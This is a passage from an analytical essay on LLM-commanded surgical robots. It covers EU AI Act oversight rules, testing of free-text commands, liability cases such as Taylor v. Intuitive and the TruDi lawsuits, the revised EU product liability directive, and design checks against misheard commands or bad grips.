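This gives the company a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the robot. If it launches in July 2028 and a much safer LLM becomes available in 2029, installing the new LLM might count as a significant change and bring the whole robot under the AI Act. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Omnibus does not define how large a change has to be, so some companies may keep the less safe model to avoid the risk. The AI Act lets the maker of a system that keeps learning after sale describe changes in advance, much like an American change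 control plan, but this is of little use to a company whose robot has never been through an AI Act assessment.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, whose wording the Omnibus left unchanged, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

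The supervising surgeon must be able to understand what the robot can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. The surgeon must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and be able to disregard or override the robot's output and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar means. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this job to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

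A drawing of the planned stitches would help to meet these requirements but would not be enough, as STAR's corrections in live pigs showed. The surgeon also needs to see what the robot is doing during the stitch and have time to react.

The "safe state" is the hardest part for a suturing robot. The arms can stop between stitches, but if the needle is halfway through a vessel wall, holding it rigidly could tear the wall when the patient breathes, and letting go would leave the needle loose in the tissue. The company would have to choose a response for each stage of the stitch and show the notified body that it works. Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly the robot must stop or how reliably a surgeon must be able to catch its mistakes.

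### Two technical documents on robots and autonomy

Companies usually turn broad legal requirements into engineering ones by following technical standards. For robotically assisted surgical equipment, the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 80601-2-77, which supplements its general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It covers basic safety, such as protection from moving parts, and essential performance, meaning functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. The standard dates from 2019, before researchers connected LLMs to surgical robots. A robot arm could move exactly as its controller directed and still sew the wrong tissue because the LLM had selected it.

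IEC TR 60601-4-1, from 2017, covers medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than requirements that a company can certify against. The four-part division of work mentioned with the autonomy scale comes from this report. In the typed-command robot, the LLM and the planning software generate the stitches, the surgeon selects them, the robot executes them, and the surgeon and the software both monitor. Laying out the work this way helps engineers find gaps, such as a fault that the software cannot detect and the surgeon cannot see on the screen.

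Lee and colleagues criticize the report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, proposes that the maker declare, for every automated function, where it works, what conditions it needs, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who can override it and who is accountable. For typed commands, declaring where the function works is the difficult part, because the maker would have to define which sentences the robot can handle.

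### Testing commands that nobody can list

Engineers traditionally test medical software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

If a robot takes commands from a fixed menu of four actions, 10 named targets and five stitch spacings, it has 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 possible commands, and a tester can check the plan for every one. If surgeons can express each command in 50 ways, there are 10,000 sentences, still few enough to test in software without moving a robot. But surgeons also refer back to what they have just said, as in "same again, but closer to the edge", so testers need to check sequences of sentences too. A sequence of three has 10,000^3, or a trillion, combinations,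 not counting typing errors or unexpected requests.

The company can only sample from these. Suppose it tries 1,000 typical commands and the robot interprets all of them correctly. The highest error rate p that is reasonably compatible with this result is given by

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

An error rate of 0.3% sounds low. If a surgeon types 20 commands in an operation, however, the chance of at least one misreading is

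1 − 0.997^20 ≈ 0.06,

or about one operation in 17. To get that below one in 1,000, the company would need roughly 60,000 test commands without an error.

Even that result would apply only to commands like those in the sample. Surgeons probably phrase commands differently when a patient is bleeding, and those commands matter most. An average also treats all errors alike, although stitches 4 mm apart instead of 3 mm are much less serious than a stitch through the wrong duct. Neither US nor EU rules yet specify how many commands to try, who should write them, how to weight the dangerous ones or what error rate is acceptable. The FDA's list of abilities includes rewording and repetition, but the agency is still asking how large the samples should be in clinical confirmation. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number.

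### A fixed list or free text

The main argument for a fixed list of commands is that testers can check every one. The robot gives the same response to the same command, surgeons can learn in training what each command does, and the company can describe the list precisely to a regulator. Surgeons have already worked this way with later versions of AESOP, which moved the camera in response to a small set of spoken commands. A fixed list also avoids the sensitivity to wording that one model in SurgVLA-Bench showed.

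A fixed list of commands cannot cover everything that happens in an operation. If the robot approaches the wrong vessel and the list has no command to redirect it, the surgeon has to stop the robot and take over, or choose the closest command and hope that the robot does the right thing. People also forget commands under pressure, especially those they rarely use. With free text, surgeons can instruct the robot much as they would a human assistant, and can describe anatomy that the designers never considered.

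A company could accept free text and still limit what reaches the robot. The LLM would translate each sentence into a form with a few fields, such as action, target, number of stitches and spacing. Ordinary software would reject values outside fixed limits, and the robot would show the surgeon the completed form and the marked target before moving. Engineers could then test every combination of values the form allows on the robot, and test the translation separately on a very large number of sentences. Innolitics describes a similar principle in UpDoc's device.

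The remaining danger is that the LLM fills in a form that looks plausible but is wrong. If it mistranslates one sentence in 100 and the surgeon catches nine in 10 of these errors, one command in 1,000 will still produce the wrong stitches. The company would have to measure the surgeons' catch rate by giving busy, tired surgeons forms that contain deliberate mistakes. For a first product, having the LLM fill in a form is still a better design than having it write new code for the arms during the operation, because the set of possible movements is small enough to test.

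## Who is liable when a robot injures a patient

Courts decide who pays when a surgical robot injures someone, even if regulators allowed the robot to be sold. They mostly apply rules written for surgeons who hold the instruments and for machines that do only what surgeons make them do. Two American disputes come close to the case of a robot that follows typed commands, although no robot acted by itself in either. In one, a surgeon controlled a da Vinci robot throughout the operation. In the other, software displayed the position of a surgeon's instruments, allegedly incorrectly.

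### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, the surgeon Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first unsupervised operation with the robot.

Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases, but Taylor's case was not simple. The company recommended a body mass index below 30, and his was 39. It advised against operating on people who had had lower abdominal surgery, and he had had three such operations. It also warned surgeons to tilt the patient steeply head-down, but Bildsten did not do this because of Taylor's weight. During the operation, Taylor's rectal wall tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery and another surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor suffered respiratory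 and kidney failure and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. After he died, his widow, Josette, continued the case. Every defendant except Intuitive settled before the trial. The trial judge dismissed all the claims against Intuitive except the claim that its warnings were inadequate. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, so the company won.

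The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017). Justice Owens wrote for the majority that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so. Intuitive had relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who passes on what they need to know. The court answered that the surgeon is not an intermediary between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital buys the robot and decides which surgeons may use it, and it cannot set sensible requirements without knowing the risks. Owens compared this to an aircraft manufacturer, which has to give the manual to the airline as well as the pilots.

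Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two supervised robotic operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Taylor's operation was Bildsten's third, so an experienced surgeon would have supervised it under either of those rules. A warning to the hospital might have protected Taylor by leading it to require more supervised operations, even though Bildsten ignored the warnings he received.

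The court also changed the test for the warnings from negligence, which the first jury had considered, to strict liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an inadequate warning even if it took reasonable care.

The court ordered a new trial and did not find Intuitive liable. The new jury would have to decide whether Intuitive had warned the hospital adequately and whether a better warning would have prevented the injury. It could also find that Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", which would free Intuitive from liability. The court did not decide whether a manufacturer must train surgeons, because Taylor's widow had not pursued that argument on appeal.

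Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but dissented because she thought only the hospital could sue over it. In her view, Taylor's widow was trying to recover for the hospital's mistake in approving Bildsten, a claim the widow had already settled. Lawyers who write from the manufacturers' side also criticized the ruling. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) calls it an unwarranted expansion of the duty. Morrison Foerster's *Expanding duties, eroding protections* describes it as an outlier that courts in other states are unlikely to follow.

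If other courts follow it, the maker of a typed-command robot would have to tell hospitals which phrases the robot tends to misread and how much practice surgeons need. A hospital that received this information and still approved a surgeon after two operations would have a harder time defending that decision.

### The TruDi lawsuits

TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not move anything. In 2021, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

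A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports to the FDA about TruDi from before and after the change. The agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before it, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe at least 10 patients injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

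Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, treated both by inflating a balloon to widen a sinus opening. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean during her operation in June 2022, and that this led to an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Donna Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery burst during an operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit also claims that Dean had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims. By 2024, Acclarent had paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Dean's lawyer said he could not comment.

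Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries.

To find out whether she had a case against Acclarent, Ralph asked a Texas court to order the company to answer questions under oath and hand over documents about the AI. The trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the order in June 2024. Justice Walker (2024) explained in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Texas allows such questioning before a lawsuit only if its likely benefit outweighs the burden, and that Ralph had not shown this. Her lawyer had acknowledged that she already had evidence of complaints and a recall, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier.

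Ralph could still seek the same documents after she sued, but the ruling meant she had to begin an expensive product case without knowing whether the surgeon or the software was at fault. She had only two weeks after the ruling to sue.

### Eight reports before, a hundred after

Reports about TruDi rose from about 2.7 a year to about 25 a year, if the second period lasted four years. That is a ninefold increase, but the Reuters investigation does not include the number of operations, so the rate per operation is unknown. If surgeons used TruDi 3,000 times a year before the change and 28,000 times a year afterwards, the rate would be about 0.09% in both periods.

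The share of problems that people report can change too. American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. If hospitals and doctors reported one problem in 10 at first, then one in two after hearing about other cases, the count would rise fivefold even if the device were no less safe. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident.

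Integra is right that a report doesn't establish the cause of an injury. Surgeons can injure the carotid artery during sinus surgery without any navigation system, so a report that they were using TruDi does not show that TruDi was wrong. Such reports are also too weak to show that the AI is safe.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only 115 of them (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming, and some of those may have another explanation. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, but the company says its own review found only one missed event.

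Recalls allow a somewhat better comparison. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. According to Tuoi Tre News, this was about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. This suggests that AI devices reach the market with more problems, but does not show that the AI in TruDi caused a stroke. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar operations with and without the AI, or investigators would have to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its real position in each case.

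### Malpractice, hospital negligence and product liability

An injured patient can usually bring several claims at once. The details vary by country and by US state, but the main claims require the following.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The surgeon | The surgeon did not meet the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon, and this caused the injury |
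| Hospital negligence | The hospital | The hospital failed in its own duties, such as checking surgeons' competence or maintaining equipment, and this caused the injury |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, and sometimes a component's supplier | The product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the defect caused the injury |

A hospital may also have to pay for the negligence of a surgeon it employs, even if its own procedures were sound.

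In malpractice cases, expert witnesses normally describe what a competent surgeon would have done. In Taylor, a urologist who testified for Intuitive said that Bildsten had been negligent. Few surgeons have supervised an autonomous robot, so there is no established practice for witnesses to describe. Courts may turn to the manufacturer's manual instead, which would give the company some influence over what counts as a surgeon's mistake. For example, if the manual requires surgeons to "monitor the gripper at all times", a surgeon who looks away for two seconds has broken that rule.

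Product claims depend less on the surgeon's behaviour but often require expensive technical evidence. In many American states, a patient who blames the design has to show that a safer one was feasible. For a suturing robot, the safer design might include a controller that prevents it from pulling beyond a fixed limit.

How a device reached the market can also affect a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have premarket approval. Its earlier ruling in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) usually allows claims over devices cleared through 510(k). A patient may therefore find it easier to sue over a robot cleared through 510(k), which involves less scrutiny than premarket approval.

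### The revised European directive

In the European Union, a patient injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. These rules date from 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces them with rules that explicitly cover software.

Software now counts as a product, unless it is free and open-source and its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An LLM on an outside server that interprets a robot's commands fits this description. Its supplier could be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer, unless the supplier proves that the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect.

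A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. A robot does not become defective merely because a better version comes out.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a patient sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of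 damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

If the patient has established a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. In a technically complex case, the court may presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and would have excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

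The EU's highest court had already held in 2015 that a pacemaker could be defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. The patient did not have to prove that the individual pacemaker was faulty. This reasoning applies even better to software, because every robot running the same version has the same code.

### Dates, national laws and an abandoned proposal

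The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it covers a robot that first goes on sale on 9 December. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. The German government submitted the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill to replace the product liability law of 1989. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the bill had its first reading on 4 March 2026 and is planned to take effect on 9 December. Other countries' laws should be similar, because states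 can make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it.

The directive does not cover claims that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof when an AI system causes damage, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues a hospital over its supervision of a robot therefore has to rely on national law, and may find it harder to get evidence than one who sues the manufacturer.

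### "Dilate by 5 mm"

Suppose a surgeon is repairing an artery and has clamped its open end at two points. The surgeon types "dilate by 5 mm", meaning that the robot should grip the rim at a third point and pull it outward by that distance. The robot pulls the right distance but grips the wall 1 mm from the edge instead of 4 mm. The wall tears, and the patient needs a second operation.

The malpractice claim is weak on these facts because the command was reasonable and the robot chose where to grip. The patient would have to show that a competent surgeon would have noticed the bad grip in time and stopped the pull. A claim against the hospital would require a further failing, such as poor training or a camera that the hospital knew was faulty.

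The product claim is stronger. In the United States, the patient's expert could point out that a program built in 2022 already calculated its grip from the shape of the rim, and that a simple check could have rejected any grip within 3 mm of the edge. In the European Union, the patient could use the operation notes to make the claim plausible and ask the court to order the release of the robot's records. If the records showed the 1 mm grip, the patient could use them to prove the defect. The court would then probably presume that the grip caused the tear, because gripping too close to the edge typically causes this kind of damage. The manufacturer could still try to prove that the artery was so diseased that it would have torn anyway.

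**An ambiguous command.** Now suppose the LLM takes "by 5 mm" as an increase in diameter. If the artery is 5 mm wide, its circumference would go from

π × 5 ≈ 15.7 mm to π × 10 ≈ 31.4 mm,

so the robot would try to stretch the wall to twice its length. The manufacturer could argue that the surgeon should have been clearer, especially if the manual gives a standard phrase. But a company that lets surgeons type freely can expect short, ambiguous commands, and it could have made the robot ask what the surgeon meant. A court could well decide that both were at fault.

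The patient's compensation may depend on where the operation took place. Suppose the damage is $1 million or €1 million, and the court holds the manufacturer 60% responsible and the surgeon 40%. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer would owe $600,000, and the patient would have to collect the other $400,000 from the surgeon. Under the EU directive, another person's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, so the manufacturer would owe the full €1 million and could then try to recover €400,000 from the surgeon under national law.

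If the surgeon had approved a plan that marked the grip point on the screen before the robot moved, that approval could matter a great deal. Approving a marker that was obviously too close to the edge would be good evidence of negligence. Approval would matter much less if the screen showed the correct point and the gripper missed it, or if the plan said only "grasp the rim".

An American manufacturer might argue that the surgeon's approval was a superseding cause, as Intuitive argued about Bildsten's decisions. Owens noted that courts have allowed this argument when a manufacturer gave a warning and did not foresee that the user would ignore it. The robot's manufacturer would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee a surgeon's mistake. It added the approval step because it knew the LLM would sometimes be wrong, and it should have expected tired surgeons to miss some of the errors.

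Suppose the robot starts gripping too high after the LLM's supplier installs a new version. A European manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. The EU's product liability directive removes this defence for software updates within the manufacturer's control, including updates by others that the manufacturer has authorized or agreed to. It also removes the defence when the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed for safety, so a company cannot avoid liability just by refusing to update the model.

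If the hospital had installed a different LLM without the manufacturer's consent, it could itself become liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial. In the United States, it is not obvious whether a notice about Monday night's update should go to the hospital, the surgeon or both. The Taylor ruling relied on a duty to provide warnings "with the product", but Washington's statute deals separately with warnings after manufacture, which go to "product users".

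Finally, suppose the robot displayed "grip close to edge, risk of tearing" and the surgeon told it to continue. This case is closest to Taylor, and the malpractice claim against the surgeon would be much stronger. But if the same message appeared 30 times a day and was nearly always wrong, surgeons would predictably stop paying attention to it. The patient could also ask why the robot could still pull after detecting a dangerous grip. Under the EU directive, the surgeon's decision would not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the robot was defective. The manufacturer would do better to argue that a clear, reliable warning made the robot safe enough.

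### Blaming the supervisor

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even an operator who had little control. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

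One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Many accounts emphasized the pilots' errors, but Elish argues that automation had also left them with little practice for suddenly having to fly by hand.

A surgeon who supervises a robot could be held responsible for an injury they had little chance of preventing. If the robot pulls at 10 mm per second, a 5 mm pull takes half a second, which leaves the surgeon almost no time to notice a bad grip and press a pedal. The manual may still say that the surgeon is responsible for stopping unsafe movements, and the company could cite this rule after every injury, even though it knows nobody could follow it.

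Neither Taylor nor TruDi fits Elish's description perfectly. Bildsten had full control of the robot and chose an unsuitable patient against clear advice, so blaming him was reasonable. Dean's position was closer to Elish's description. Ralph's lawyer told the court that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and if the screen was wrong, he was acting on false information. But both patients sued Acclarent, so the blame was not limited to the surgeon.

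The argument for a clear human duty is that patients need somebody in the room who is responsible for them. The surgeon knows the patient's history and can decide not to use the robot. A surgeon who expected the manufacturer to pay for every injury might watch less carefully. If responsibility is spread among a surgeon, a hospital, a robot maker and an LLM supplier, each can assume that another will catch the problem. In Taylor, the court cited this kind of incentive to explain why hospitals have their own duties, reasoning that liability gives them a financial reason to make sure their staff are competent.

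A manufacturer that can blame surgeons for a robot's bad grip has less reason to fix it. A fair rule would hold surgeons to duties they can perform, such as choosing suitable patients, checking the plan, keeping the camera's view clear and refusing to continue when something looks wrong. The manufacturer should be liable for movements too fast for anyone to stop. This would protect patients better than requiring surgeons to stop every mistake, which nobody can do.

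The EU directive goes partway towards this rule, because a manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the surgeon. But the surgeon can still be sued for malpractice, asked by the manufacturer to pay a share of the cost, or disciplined professionally. The directive also lets companies and hospitals divide the cost between themselves by contract. A hospital with enough bargaining power could require the manufacturer to pay for any injury in which the surgeon followed the instructions, while a weaker one might have to pay for those injuries itself.

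### What the patient agreed to

Before an operation, the surgeon has to explain the important risks and the alternatives and get the patient's consent. In the United States, a patient who sues over poor disclosure generally has to show that the surgeon left out an important risk, that this risk caused the injury, and that the patient would have refused the operation if properly informed. Some states require surgeons to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

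Bildsten obtained Taylor's consent, but the court's opinion does not record whether he mentioned that this would be his first unsupervised operation with the robot. Many patients would consider that important. With an autonomous robot, a patient would also want to know which parts of the operation it performs by itself, how often it has done them in living patients, and whether the surgeon can finish by hand. The term "robot-assisted surgery" would be misleading on the consent form because most people would take it to mean that the surgeon makes every movement.

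Updates to the LLM make consent harder. If the LLM changes between a patient's consent and the operation, the success rate the surgeon quoted may no longer apply. The hospital could avoid this by postponing updates until it has tested them and revised what surgeons tell patients.

A patient's consent to the risk of a torn artery does not excuse negligence, such as a careless choice of grip. In the European Union, a consent form also cannot remove a patient's right to compensation for a defective product, because the product liability directive prohibits contract terms that limit this liability.

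### The log as a witness

Each version of the torn-vessel case depends on facts that a surgeon may not remember accurately. A useful log would record the exact command, the LLM's version and full output, the plan shown on the screen and the time of the approval. It would also record the gripper's measured path, any warnings and any attempt to stop the robot. If the LLM's output specified a grip 4 mm from the edge but the gripper closed at 1 mm, investigators should examine the arm and its calibration. If the output specified 1 mm, they should examine the LLM and the checks that did not reject that number.

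Ralph lacked this kind of evidence before she sued. Her lawyer said that information from the surgeon and from the company that monitored her nerves during the operation had not shown what caused the injury. A record of the instrument positions on TruDi's screen, compared with scans of the damaged artery, might have narrowed down the possible causes.

A log can also be wrong or incomplete. The gripper's recorded position comes from the robot's sensors, so if the arm is badly calibrated, the log may show a perfect grip while the gripper tears the vessel. Video from the endoscope would provide a separate check. An approval after 1.5 seconds may look careless in court even if the surgeon had already been studying the vessel for 10 minutes, which the log will not show. Hospitals should keep recordings that give this context as well as the surgeon's clicks.

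Investigators could also replay the command, using the same images and the same version of the LLM. An LLM may give different answers to the same input, so a single correct replay would prove little. If the LLM chose a dangerous grip in eight of 100 replays, that would be evidence of a defect in every robot using that version. Investigators could run this test only if someone had kept that version, which the LLM's supplier may have withdrawn by then.

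A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could destroy the best evidence before the patient suspects the robot. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Under the directive, a patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

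The presumption against a manufacturer that withholds evidence may not help if the hospital holds the only log. The presumption applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the defendant in a product claim is normally the manufacturer. The hospital could solve this by keeping a sealed copy for as long as patients can sue. Ten years would be a sensible minimum, since the directive generally ends claims after that. The manufacturer should not hold the only copy either, because it has an interest in what the log shows.

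## Where commands fail and how surgeons intervene: the cases compared

A robot can grip an artery badly because of a misheard word, a wrong label in the camera image or a slack cable. The table compares how eight systems receive commands and what might stop a bad command. The last column gives each system's test that came closest to surgery on a living patient.

| System | Form of command | Who plans | Check before motion | Who can stop it | Most realistic setting |
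|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFIA | Typed sentence | LLM | Vision software must find the named object | The LLM can hand back control; no test of a surgeon's stop | Phantom (dilation only in simulation) |
| STAR | Clicks on a screen | Planning software | Operator approves the row of stitches and, in pigs, each firing of the needle | Operator | Four live pigs |
| SutureBot | Two points on the image | Learned networks | A person can check the points and the current phrase | A person watching | Silicone pad |
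| SRT-H | Phrases from its own high-level policy, or speech | High-level policy | New decision every three seconds, with no human approval | Surgeon, though nobody had to in the main trials | Removed pig organs |
| Sentire | None announced | Learned policy | Vision software interprets the endoscope image | A supervisor, by means the company has not explained | One live pig |
| Groin-vessel needle robot | Points marked on a scan of the leg | Planning software | Software rejects unreachable or unsuitable insertion points | A person takes over to insert the guide-wire | Two live pigs in shock |
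| Guide-wire robot | Target on an image | Learned network | The network can request contrast dye | A person took over during training | 3D-printed channels |
| Mouse-injection agent | Written aim and a list of therapies | LLM | Human approval, plus limits on range and volume | Veterinarian, with a power switch | One live mouse |

SuFIA accepts the widest range of movement commands and requires the fewest checks, whereas in STAR's pig tests and the mouse experiment, a person approved each irreversible step.

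### Misheard and mistyped words

Speech recognition is difficult in operating rooms because masks muffle voices, suction and alarms add noise, and several people may talk at once. A surgeon may also say "we should clip that next" to a colleague without meaning it as a command to the robot. Having the surgeon hold down a pedal while giving a command would keep the robot from acting on such remarks, but the software could still misrecognize a word.

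The trials provide little evidence of how often errors occur with spoken commands. SuFIA's users typed their commands. SRT-H accepts speech, but its high-level policy generated the commands in the eight main trials.

Wrong numbers are the most obvious danger. SuFIA's dilation command specifies a grip 15 mm below a point on the vessel, and "fifteen" sounds much like "fifty". A surgeon who types can make a similar mistake by leaving out the decimal point in "1.5".

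Having the robot read each command back would catch many of these errors, as readback does between pilots and air traffic controllers. The robot would display or speak its interpretation, such as "grip 50 mm below the marked point", and wait for the surgeon to confirm it. It should obey "stop" without confirmation, because it would keep moving while it waited. Someone could also alter a command deliberately, so the robot should accept commands only from authorized users and apply the same fixed limits to every command.

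### Whose left?

A read-back helps only if it states how the robot interpreted the command. If the surgeon says "pull left" and the robot repeats "pull left", the robot may still pull in a direction the surgeon didn't intend.

When a surgeon faces a patient, the patient's left is on the surgeon's right. Turning the endoscope changes which way is left in the image, and the robot's arm has its own coordinate axes. Moghani and colleagues tell the LLM which way the axes point, so "left" has one meaning for SuFIA's software, but the surgeon has to know that meaning too. If the surgeon wants a 5 mm pull to one side and the robot pulls 5 mm to the other, the gripper ends up 10 mm from where it should be.

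SRT-H has a related problem, because its "left tube" could be either the duct or the artery.

An arrow drawn on the endoscope image would show which direction the robot is treating as left. It would work less well for SuFIA's actual command, to pull the vessel "backward to the left". Movement towards or away from the camera looks short on a flat screen, so a second view or a number beside the arrow would help.

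Some commands are ambiguous because they leave something out. When told only to dilate the vessel, for example, the LLM sometimes added a lift. The surgeon might notice the lift in a drawing of the plan, but would have no reason to expect it from the command.

### The wrong vessel

A robot can apply even a clear command to the wrong object. When SuFIA searched for a needle, for example, the results also included the robot's arm. It is harder to tell how often robots choose the wrong vessel, because SurgVLA-Bench's success rates for vessel clipping do not separate clips on the wrong part from clips that missed the vessel altogether. Clipping the wrong part would usually be much worse.

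Sun and colleagues found that training a model on cluttered scenes can make it perform worse in them than training it on scenes with a single object. They took models trained on single-object scenes and tested them among similar objects without further training. OpenVLA trained this way was much better at picking up gauze than the version trained on cluttered scenes, which had succeeded in only 8% of trials. Sun and colleagues suggest that the simpler scenes taught it more clearly what gauze looks like. Needle pickup became slightly worse, so training on simpler scenes does not help with every task.

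The most direct check is for the system to highlight the chosen object and the surgeon to confirm it before the robot moves. This takes a second or two, and the surgeon does not have to read code or coordinates.

A forbidden zone gives separate protection. The surgeon outlines a structure that the instrument must not touch, such as the main bile duct, and the controller blocks any movement into that region. This works even if the LLM's interpretation of the command is wrong, because the controller does not use that interpretation.

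In soft tissue, though, the structure moves. Suppose two vessels lie 5 mm apart and breathing moves them by up to 4 mm. A zone fixed in space needs a 4 mm margin around the protected vessel, which leaves only 1 mm for work on the other. If the margin is smaller, the protected vessel can move out of the zone. Software would have to track the vessel and move the zone with it, so the protection would again depend on the camera.

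### A bad plan for the right target

All three of SuFIA's planning failures at the vessel rim involved the gripper's rotation. Sun and colleagues similarly attribute the poor needle pickup in SurgVLA-Bench to all four models' failure to learn how to rotate the gripper for a thin, curved needle. Because the problem appears both in SuFIA, which writes code, and in models that turn images into movements, gripper rotation deserves its own check.

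A line showing the gripper's path would not reveal this error, because the path can be correct while the jaws face the wrong way. The display should show the open jaws at the grip point, with one jaw inside the vessel and one outside. For the pull, it should also mark where the jaws will end up.

This check needs a plan made before the robot moves. SuFIA's code could supply one, but SutureBot and SRT-H work out their movements as they go. With these two, the surgeon can approve the target and the task, but the controller has to monitor and restrict the movement.

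### A good plan and a bad movement

The robot can also fail to carry out a correct plan, as when SRT-H's clip applier closed in on both tubes. Checking the command or the plan would not reveal such an error.

A force limit would stop a dangerous pull whether the cause is a wrong number, a bad grip or a patient who has moved, and the controller can react far faster than a person. But the limit has to suit the tissue. A force that a healthy artery withstands may tear a diseased one, and a gripper holding only a thin edge of tissue can tear it with very little force. The sensor also has to measure the force at the instrument's tip, which STAR's sensor outside the body could not do.

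Limits on speed and position are easier to build. The controller enforced both throughout the phantom tests in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*. These limits reduce the damage a bad movement can do, but they allow any slow movement inside the workspace, including a cut in the wrong place.

### Five models that disagree

A robot could signal for help before it makes a mistake if it had a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested such a measure on a dVRK in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*. The robot had to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a target shape.

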